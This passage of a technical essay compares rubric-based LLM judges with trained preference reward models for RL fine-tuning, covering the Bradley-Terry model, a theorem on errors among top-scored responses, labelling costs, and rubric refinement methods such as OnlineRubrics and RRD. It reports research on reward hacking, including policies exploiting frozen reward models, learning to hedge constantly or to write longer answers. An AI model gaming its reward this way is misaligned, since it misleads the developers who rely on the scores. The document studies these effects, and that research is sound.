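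So when both responses pass every criterion, preferences for length, formatting and tone are likely to return. Position bias also returns, but requiring the judge to pick the same response in both orders can remove it. It is still unclear how strong the other preferences are with a detailed rubric and a current judge, because none of these experiments varied the rubric while keeping the responses tied in this way. A direct test would take pairs of responses that pass every criterion and that experts consider equally good, lengthen one response in each pair without adding content, and have the same judge compare them with and without the rubric. About 130 pairs per condition would usually be enough to detect a judge that picks the longer response 62% of the time. Detecting a modest difference between the two conditions would take several times as many.

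## How this relates to reward models trained on preferences

Like a judge with a rubric, a preference reward model can separate two answers that both meet every criterion, and it may share the judge's bias towards length or style. The reward model scores every response with one rule learned from thousands of past choices, while the judge makes a new choice for each pair.

### Two answers that both pass

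Suppose two answers to the bicarbonate question pass all seven criteria, and a preference reward model, which scores each answer separately and without the rubric, gives them 3.1 and 3.3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the second should win about 55% of comparisons, which is close to a tie, but GRPO still favours it because its score is higher. The reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score.

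A judge comparing two answers under the rubric can declare a tie if its instructions allow it. It judges each pair separately, so it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whereas a reward model's scores always put the answers in a single order.

A reward model's errors come mainly from its training pairs. It picks up biases from them, such as a bias toward longer responses, and it may misjudge kinds of response they didn't include. Such misjudgments become more likely as the policy improves beyond the models that wrote the responses in those pairs. Developers usually freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so the policy can learn to exploit these errors. A judge's errors also come from its training, and from misread criteria, the order of the responses and chance. Its bias toward longer responses can be as persistent as a reward model's.

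### Why the highest scores matter most

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about which errors in a reward do the most damage. They consider training that maximises the average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. A smaller β lets the policy move further. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

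At β = 0.1, raising a response's score by 0.1 multiplies its relative probability by e, or about 2.7. The average quality of the trained policy's responses is then

expected quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

f converts true quality into a score, so f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response that scores u. The formula averages true quality with weights that rise exponentially with the score.

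The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the starting policy, which holds if quality means rank, so that a response of quality 0.9 is better than 90% of the starting policy's responses. Scores are assumed to have the same even spread, so the reward can misorder responses but cannot tie them. Finally, the score must depend on quality alone, so a longer response cannot score higher than an equally good shorter one. The formula still holds without this last assumption if f⁻¹(u) stands for the average quality of the responses that score u.

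The share of the weight on the top tenth of scores is

(1 − e^(−0.1/β)) / (1 − e^(−1/β))

which is 40% at β = 0.2 and 63% at β = 0.1. The bottom tenth carries 0.4% and less than 0.01%. Reversing the order within the top tenth costs about 90 times as much as reversing it within the bottom tenth at β = 0.2, and about 8,100 times as much at β = 0.1.

The table, calculated from the formula, shows the expected quality when the reward correctly ranks everything outside the top tenth. The theorem doesn't cover ties, so the column for ties assumes that tied responses keep the same total probability and share it equally.

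| β | Weight on the top tenth | Correct order | Top tenth tied | Top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.890 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.950 | 0.936 | 0.923 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The last row shows very strong optimisation. With a correct reward, the policy produces only the best response, which has a quality of 1.00. With a tie, it spreads its probability over the whole top tenth, whose average quality is 0.95. With a reversed order, it produces only the worst response in that tenth, which has a quality of 0.90. A tie-breaker that gives the correct order with probability p, and the reversed order otherwise, therefore leads to an expected quality of 0.90 + 0.10p, which is better than a tie only if p is above one half. A tie-breaker that is right 55% of the time gains only 0.005 over a tie, and one that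 is right 43% of the time, like the length-biased judge in the earlier example, does worse than a tie.

The other rows show that mistakes in ordering the top tenth do little harm under moderate optimisation. At β = 0.1, the trained policy's average response is about as good as the best of nine from the starting policy, and reversing the order of the top tenth lowers quality by 0.01. Giving top scores to bad responses does far more harm. If the best and worst tenths swapped scores, expected quality at the same β would fall from 0.90 to 0.33. So a rubric that ties the excellent responses but keeps the bad ones below them avoids most of the possible loss.

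Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a reward needs only to rank the best responses correctly. Under their formula, this holds only when optimisation is strong. A reward that ranked the top tenth correctly and reversed the other nine tenths would give 0.64 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.90 for a fully correct order. At β = 0.02, it would give 0.97, compared with 0.98. They set the penalty at 0.01 in their training runs, but GRPO rescales the rewards and training stops after a limited number of steps, so it is hard to say which value of β describes a real run.

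The theorem covers only the end point of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a simplified policy that answers a single prompt changes during training. In the simplest version of the model, the push on each response is its probability multiplied by its advantage. An excellent response with a probability of 1% and an advantage of 0.5 gets a push of 0.005. A mediocre one with a probability of 40% and an advantage of 0.1 gets 0.04, eight times as much.

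Errors in scoring responses that the policy rarely writes have little effect, even if those responses are excellent. Some errors even help. A common but mediocre response can hold up progress for a long time, and scoring it too low steers the policy away from it. The theorem's conclusion is therefore weaker for a policy that rarely writes excellent responses. Once nearly every response passes the rubric, however, strong responses are common, and Shang and colleagues' argument gives no reason to ignore errors in scoring them.

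### What it costs to label close pairs

A reward model can learn to order excellent responses only if its training pairs show which one is better, and these are the most expensive pairs to label reliably. If people prefer one response with probability p, the number of independent judgments needed to tell this from chance at the 95% level is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

Detecting a 75% preference takes about 12 judgments, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 380. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. At that speed, the 75% pair would take 23 minutes of a lawyer's time and the 55% pair about 12 hours. These counts give only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the formula assumes that the observed share equals the true one. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 29 judgments for the 75% pair and 780 for the 55% pair.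 For close pairs, halving the gap in Bradley-Terry scores quadruples the number of judgments needed.

A reward model pools labels across pairs, so it doesn't need enough labels on each pair to determine which response is better. If the same quality separates good from better answers on many prompts, the model can learn as much from one label on each of 380 pairs as from 380 labels on one pair. But pooling helps only with qualities that recur. The false claim about potassium matters for a narrow set of medical questions, and a general collection of pairs may contain few examples of it.

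The cost also depends on how clear the prompt is. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which every prompt has its own noise level q:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/q))

A score gap of 1.1 gives a 75% preference when q is 1 but only 55% when q is 5.5, so the same difference in quality can take 12 judgments to detect on one prompt and 380 on another. Preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, which isn't enough to tell whether the annotator found the choice easy or chose almost at random.

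People also change their minds about close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called one "much better", and in 17 of the 29 pairs (59%) where they had called one "slightly better". The samples are too small to establish that these rates differ, but the researchers trained and tested only on the clear preferences. This left 291 of 673 pairs and excluded most of the close choices, which would matter when every response passes.

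Knowing how strong each preference is can reduce the number of pairs needed to train a reward model. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement between annotators as a measure of strength and matches the benchmark accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement requires several people to label the same pair, so the number of labels may not fall by as much.

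### How well reward models rank strong responses

Reward models are good at telling right answers from wrong ones but poor at recognising equally good ones. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, since Farah won the men's doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win that year. In a Bradley-Terry model, the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah means near certainty that Djokovic is the better answer.

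On the part of RewardBench 2 that has several correct answers per prompt, four reward models scored the correct answer higher in 93% to 99% of right-wrong pairs, but gave equally good answers equal scores in only 35% to 45% of cases. Two scores counted as equal if they differed by no more than a tenth of the spread in scores for that prompt. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses a less strict metric, which requires only that the gap in scores between right and wrong answers exceed the spread among the right ones.

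A policy can exploit these false differences. Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on pairs whose labels mostly favoured the response that followed the instructions. In 10% or 20% of the pairs, the responses were equally correct and the label favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". At 20%, the policy learned to hedge constantly and became worse at the task. Separating tied responses by a preference unrelated to quality can therefore harm a policy even when most of the reward is sound.

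The paper restores ties by running the reward model four times with small random parts of the network switched off, and giving responses the same reward if their scores are too close to separate reliably. This improved results by more than one standard deviation in ten of 24 training comparisons with real reward models, and the paper reports no significant losses. However, one average on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after a training run failed.

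Three other studies test whether reward models can pick the better of two good responses. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the models picked the intended response. The last column covers models that received both responses together. Where a study tested several models, the figure is their average.

| Pairs | Preference reward models | Models that compare both responses |
|---|---|---|
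| Creative writing, similar in correctness and length | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Answers that do or don't suit a particular user | 65.6 | 67.9 |
| Answers written with or without a user's memories | 58.8 | 59.6 |

The writing pairs come from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P. Trained annotators scored stories, poems and other texts from 0 to 3. A pair was included only if the scores differed by at least one point and two of three annotators favoured the same text. Many pairs therefore compare a "creative" text with a "competent" one, which is not a very fine distinction. *Beyond Correctness* describes the reward models' average as indistinguishable from chance, but one of the four reached 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, well above chance. Two reward models also have identical English results in all eight genres, so one row is probably a copying error.

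Three other models in that study wrote out their reasoning before judging. The abstract gives their accuracy as 81.8%, but that is the best model's result in English. Across the three models and both languages, accuracy averaged about 65% and went as low as 50.3%. The best result shows that a model can predict most of the annotators' choices, so noisy labels alone can't explain the low scores of the others.

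The second row comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). One response in each pair addresses criteria specific to a user, and the other deliberately avoids them. Annotators rated both highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's criteria they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, peaked at 75.9%. In the main test, the models saw neither the user's history nor the criteria, so they had to guess what the user wanted. The responses that avoided the criteria also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, which may have helped the models guess. A judge with the criteria in its prompt would probably do much better, since the annotators found the difference obvious.

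In the third study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro or Claude-Opus-5 answered each person's own questions twice, once with facts about that person and once without. The reward models and the judge did little better than always guessing the more popular type of answer, and both chose the personalised answer more often than users did.

In all three studies, models that saw both responses did only 1 or 2 points better on average. Seeing both is apparently not enough to tell which of two good answers people prefer. But the models behind these averages had no detailed rubric for the prompt, so the averages don't measure what a rubric would add. OpenRS, which writes criteria for each pair, had a larger average lead over reward models.

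Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward in training. GPT-4.1 labelled one pair of responses for each of 5,000 medical prompts, and an eight-billion-parameter reward model was trained on those labels. The pairs came from the untrained policy, the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or both. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the trained policies against a fixed opponent.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
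|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs from the policy | 26.8 | 0.304 |
| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both sets of pairs | 30.7 | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 0.300 |

The reward model trained on the policy's own pairs did at least as well as the plain rubric, but rubrics refined with strong responses beat both. Adding pairs from Gemini raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues infer that these pairs taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to the judge. They acknowledge that other developers have successfully trained reward models on strong responses from other models, using up to 20 million examples. Specialised fields such as medicine rarely have that much data.

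Rubrics have trouble separating strong responses too. In the same paper, the plain rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2% of pairs from the untrained model but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the second figure doesn't mean that the rubric usually scored the worse response higher.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't reliably predict how well it will train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a benchmark can mislead if its responses differ from the ones the policy writes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge saved after 250 training steps, with an accuracy of 79.2%, produced a better policy than a later, more accurate version. However, another learned model scored the policies, and its preferences may shift on unfamiliar responses. More encouragingly, in *Calibrated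 Decision Rewards* (2026), a reward that was calibrated on answers from four other models and then frozen stayed close to the policy's true accuracy throughout training. That test used questions with an answer key, so it is weak evidence about ranking answers that are all correct.

### The case for keeping a trained reward model

A trained reward model takes little compute to run. It scores eight responses in eight passes and writes no text, while a judge needs 56 calls to compare every pair in both orders. Viswanathan and colleagues score responses repeatedly to restore ties, and even this made training only about 15% slower. Scores can also be reused, so a developer can compare today's response with last month's answer to the same prompt by looking up two numbers, without having a judge read both answers again.

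A reward model can learn preferences that nobody has written down, because its labels may come directly from users. A judge with a rubric depends on the criteria someone thought to include and on the judge's own standard of quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a small model fitted to users' choices predicted the clear preferences of new participants 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the judge.

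Human labels aren't always reliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgments about values, and medical experts may agree more often about a dose. But annotators choosing between two excellent answers are especially likely to have no firm preference, and a reward model learns from their guesses as if they were real preferences.

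The model that reached 72.8% combines both approaches. A language model read examples of users' choices and proposed criteria that might explain them, such as whether a response makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. An evaluator then compared each pair on about a dozen criteria, and a logistic regression learned how much each should count:

P(user prefers the first response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)))

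Each x is how far the first response is ahead on one criterion, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The criteria remain readable, as in a rubric, but the weights are learned from people's choices. If the evaluator finds two responses equal on every criterion, every x is zero and the prediction depends only on b, so this model also needs a criterion for whatever makes one excellent answer better than another.

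## Turning the reason for a preference into a new criterion

A judge that prefers Answer D to Answer E can also give a reason, namely that D is right about potassium and E is wrong. A developer can add that reason to the rubric and go back to scoring each response alone, instead of using the preference as a reward. Suppose the new criterion is "States that bicarbonate lowers potassium", with a weight of 3. The weights now add up to 26, so D still scores 1.0 and E drops to 23/26, or 0.88.

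The judge compared only two answers, but the criterion applies to every answer to that prompt. With its current wording, an answer that doesn't mention potassium scores 0.88, the same as E, which falsely claims that potassium rises. Adding a 2-point pitfall for that claim would separate them, giving D 28/28, the answer that omits potassium 25/28 and E 23/28.

### The refinement loop

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues refine rubrics in this way before training starts. They concentrate on strong responses because, by their theorem, errors among the best responses do the most damage. For each prompt, they collect a pool of answers from other models, and GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone. Each round then has three steps:

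1. The grader scores every answer in the pool with the current rubric, and the program picks the two highest.
2. GPT-4.1 reads these two answers and looks for features that distinguish them.
3. It revises the rubric by adding, rewriting, splitting or deleting criteria, and the next round uses the new version.

The instructions don't identify the better answer, so where the two answers differ, GPT-4.1 has to decide which one should earn the points. Each criterion should test one thing, and a grader should be able to check it without searching for information. The suggested target is for a model to fail about half of the criteria, the rate at which a verdict is most informative under item response theory. OpenRS also generates criteria from a pair of answers, but it uses them only for that pair.

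In the published example, a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, who has long used decongestants, now has chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes. Each meets eight of the nine criteria, missing only the medical disclaimer, so they tie at 18/20. The table shows how the revised rubric separates them.

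| Part of the revised rubric | Points available | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine original criteria, some reworded | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| One extra point for recommending antibiotics | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New: avoids a wrong main diagnosis | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New: calls for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| New: notes that other cranial nerves may be affected | 1 | 1 | 0 |
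| **Total** | **27** | **25** | **22** |

The imaging criterion is good because it names a specific action that matters for the patient. But the verdicts don't match the answers as printed. The first answer never mentions the eye pain or the decongestants, although an original criterion worth 3 points requires it to explain them. It also doesn't mention the other cranial nerves. The answers may have lost some text in publication. Graded as printed, the first answer would have trailed by 15 to 18 before the revision and by 21 to 22 after it. Because the scores determine which answers GPT-4.1 compares, misreading a criterion can send the wrong pair into the loop.

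### Results by field

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on general, medical and financial prompts. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pairs came from a pool with one answer from each of 16 leading models. The first three columns give win rates in per cent, and the last two give scores on benchmarks with expert-written rubrics.

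| Training | General | Health | Finance | HealthBench | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| Imitation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 0.300 | 0.222 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 0.291 | 0.269 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 0.316 | 0.284 |
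| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 0.335 | 0.296 |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 0.351 | 0.302 |

The full method raised the win rate by 8.4 points on general prompts, 12.7 in health and 12.4 in finance. One great pair helped more than one good pair in every field. The benefit of diversity is less certain, because with 1,000 test prompts a difference of a point or two could be chance. In longer training runs, policies trained on the prompt-only rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on the fully refined rubrics declined much later.

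GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, refined them and judged the result. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for all three tasks to rule out disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge. The win rates therefore show how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences to a policy, and they would rise even if some of those preferences were for style. Scores on the two benchmarks are a better check because experts wrote the criteria. They rose by 17% and 12% in relative terms.

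Refinement also raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's own choices between strong responses, from 40.3% to 47.9%. This is weak evidence that the new criteria favor the better response, because ties counted as errors, and breaking ties at random in 15% of the pairs would have produced the same gain.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from comparing answers and how much from reading strong ones, because the prompt-only rubric was written without seeing any answers. A rival paper, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), helps here by testing several kinds of rubric on JudgeBench and on PPE's user votes. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge, in per cent. Without a rubric, GPT-4o chose between the two responses directly.

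| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after reading eight sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refinement loop from *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Their own method, RRD | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Most of the gain over the prompt-only rubric came from reading sample answers, and the loop added only 0.8 and 1.7 points. The sample answers in this test came from only two models, and Shen and colleagues had an interest in beating the loop. They did confirm that strong and varied answers matter. RRD's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when the samples came only from GPT-4o instead of both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

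### New criteria during training

A refined rubric can run out too. Once the policy always calls for urgent imaging, that criterion no longer separates its answers. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore look for new criteria throughout training, using the policy's own responses. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from rubrics written by people and does the following for each prompt:

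1. It forms eight pairs, each with one response from the current policy and one from a control model. The control is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair with the existing rubric and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It also looks for signs that a response is exploiting a loophole.
3. It turns these differences into criteria with positive weights, and a further call merges duplicates. About eight new criteria remain.
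4. GPT-4.1-mini grades each response alone on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO uses the scores as usual.

For a group of 16 responses, this takes eight calls to find criteria, one to merge them and 16 to grade the responses, for a total of 25. Comparing every pair would take 120 calls.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm that missing criteria can do. They assume that a response's true value is a weighted sum over every criterion that matters, of which the rubric lists only some. Then

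error in the gradient ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where G is the root-mean-square size of the gradient of a response's log-probability. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the proof assumes that everything already in the rubric belongs there. If it doesn't, the same argument adds the weight of the spurious criteria to the sum, so a spurious criterion worth 3 points raises the bound as much as a missing one.

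They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,500 general and 1,900 scientific prompts. Every column in the table is a win rate in per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses to the two sets of held-out prompts. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

| Training | General prompts | Scientific prompts | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
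|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.9 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 62.2 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 64.9 | 57.1 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| OnlineRubrics, untrained policy as control | 67.6 | 61.0 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 68.2 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

OnlineRubrics beat the human-written rubrics in every column. Unlike in *Chasing the Tail*, the model that wrote the criteria was not the one that judged responses to the held-out prompts, so preferences shared by the writer and the judge are a less likely explanation for the result.

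Criteria drawn from pairs also did better than criteria drawn from single responses in nine of the ten comparisons in the table. However, the single responses all came from the untrained policy. Only OnlineRubrics gave o3-mini responses showing what the policy had started to do during training, and that alone could explain the difference, whether or not comparing helps. Extracting criteria from the current policy's responses one at a time would have been a fairer control.

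On AlpacaEval, human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but left the length-controlled win rate unchanged. OnlineRubrics with the previous policy as control added another 8.6 points to the ordinary win rate but only 2.4 to the length-controlled one. Rubric training, with or without new criteria, seems to have taught the policy to write more, though length control may also remove some real improvement.

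This can happen even if no criterion mentions length. A short answer can meet the imaging criterion as easily as a long one, but each added criterion that rewards a further point gives long answers another chance to score. OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria to human-written rubrics that average 10 to 18. Some of the added criteria ask for concise answers, but they apparently don't fully offset the advantage of long ones.

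### Criteria from existing labels

A model can also derive criteria from labelled pairs. In *OpenRubrics*, a model writes a rubric from ranked responses, then uses it to compare those responses in pairs. *OpenRubrics* keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the label. Two preference reward models labelled the scientific and medical pairs, so the rubrics for those pairs explain the choices of the kind of model that rubrics were meant to replace.

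Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, add a step in which a model analyses each response separately, quoting the passages that support its assessment, before writing a few rules that account for the difference. They apply the same label check. They trained their rubric writer on just 3,000 examples. Across three benchmarks, an untuned eight-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% with these rules, 79.0% with rules written in a single step, and 76.4% without rules.

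### Whether a written reason is the real reason

The label check tests whether a rubric predicts the label, not whether it gives the real reason for the label. Suppose labellers preferred the longer answer in 62 of 100 pairs of equally good answers. A model asked to explain the labels could write "covers the topic thoroughly" for those 62 pairs and "is concise" for the other 38, and all 100 rubrics could pass the check. A rubric writer trained on them would include thoroughness as a criterion more often than concision, so the labellers' preference for length would look like a standard of quality. *OpenRubrics* acknowledges that its rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying data and models.

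An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that judges may not rely much on the criteria they receive. They randomly removed up to three criteria from each of a judge's training examples, most of which had at least seven, and retrained the judge. Accuracy stayed within about 0.4 points of the original 95.65%. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. The result is also consistent with a judge that decides mostly from the responses and makes little use of the criteria. Removing all the criteria, or replacing them with criteria from another prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

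Other results suggest that written criteria can reduce a judge's preference for style. On the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, the untuned judge with Liu and colleagues' rules was right 81.1% of the time, while the best scalar reward model in their comparison reached 54.3%. The judge also scored 90.4% on the Easy part, where the right response is the elaborate one, so it wasn't simply marking down elaborate answers.

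One of their examples shows both the benefit and the risk. A user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. Without rules, the judge prefers a long, heavily formatted answer that breaks off mid-sentence. With rules, it picks the short, complete one. The first rule requires a complete summary, which is reasonable. The second forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't ask for, but many executive summaries have them, so this rule may just be a preference for plain text written as a requirement.

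Training policies with derived criteria has had mixed results. *OpenRubrics* compared a policy trained on the choices of a judge that compares responses using the paper's rubrics with one trained on the choices of Skywork's reward model. On Arena-Hard, controlling for style hardly changed the rubric-trained policy's score (52.9 to 53.1) but lowered the Skywork-trained policy's from 55.1 to 50.3. On AlpacaEval, controlling for length lowered the rubric-trained policy's score more, from 47.0 to 41.3, while the Skywork-trained policy's fell from 44.8 to 41.5.

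A criterion's wording also affects how much room it leaves for bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges' leniency towards their own answers persisted on HealthBench's more subjective criteria but was comparatively low on those about following instructions, which are easier to verify. The Llama models showed little of this bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of self-preference when 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers and their own with a rubric. It also found that long answers gained nothing from their length. However, it used only one model per family, so it cannot rule out self-preference in general. Self-preference matters for the refinement loop because the pool of 16 answers includes one from GPT-4.1, which also writes the criteria.

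A written criterion has the clear advantage that someone can read it and reject it. One OnlineRubrics criterion gives 5 points for well-defined sections, subheadings or bullet points. A developer who doesn't want to reward formatting can delete that line, but couldn't see the same preference inside a pairwise verdict. Other mistakes are just as easy to spot. In the same published example, the prompt asks for a chemical synthesis, but the criteria listed for one variant concern human neurons. This may only be a mix-up in preparing the figure.

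Catching a plausible error takes more knowledge. To show what a fixed rubric can miss, Rezaei and colleagues describe two answers on how to test for carbon dioxide. Both earn full marks for saying that limewater turns milky, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they treat as a desirable quality. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that sentence would reward a false claim. A chemist would delete the criterion, but OnlineRubrics generates about eight criteria each time it processes a prompt, or roughly 80,000 over three passes through both datasets, so developers could realistically check only a sample.

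A developer could also edit the responses to test whether the judge's stated reason is the real one. If the stated reason for preferring the first answer about the girl's eye is that it calls for imaging, the developer can delete that sentence and repeat the comparison. If the judge still prefers the first answer just as strongly, it had some other reason. Lengthening the second answer without adding content would show whether that reason was length.

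### Differences that are hard to write down

A criterion works best for something that is either present or absent, such as urgent imaging. Differences in degree are harder to capture. If one response explains the partial bicarbonate dose better than the other, the obvious criterion is "explains it clearly", but both would probably pass. Some OnlineRubrics criteria have this problem. One requires a mechanistically plausible synthesis with a clear, logical justification for each step, which is close to asking whether the answer is good.

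Shen and colleagues' method, RRD, deals with this by splitting criteria. If more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, a model breaks it into narrower ones. "Explains it clearly" might become "says that overcorrection can make the blood alkaline" and "says when to repeat the blood test". The method discards criteria that overlap and those that favour a weak model's answers over a strong one's. It gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

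Splitting seems to capture more of what users like. The judge agreed with PPE's votes 73.7% of the time with RRD's rubrics and 67.1% of the time when it compared the responses directly, without a rubric. The refinement loop was slightly below direct comparison at 66.4%, although ties may have lowered its score. However, a stronger model's answers are often longer and better formatted as well as more accurate, so a criterion that rewards length or formatting could easily pass RRD's filter.

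Some qualities depend on the whole response. A good answer gives most space to what matters most, and a good story may work because it leaves something out. A response can meet a separate criterion for each part and still be badly proportioned. Taste is another difficulty because two readers may want opposite things from the same poem. Zhang and colleagues left creative writing and other open-ended requests out of their main set of general prompts, and kept only prompts for which one response could be objectively better. On a broader collection of users' prompts, from LMArena, the full method raised the win rate from 29.7% to 35.1%, a smaller gain than on any of the other three sets.
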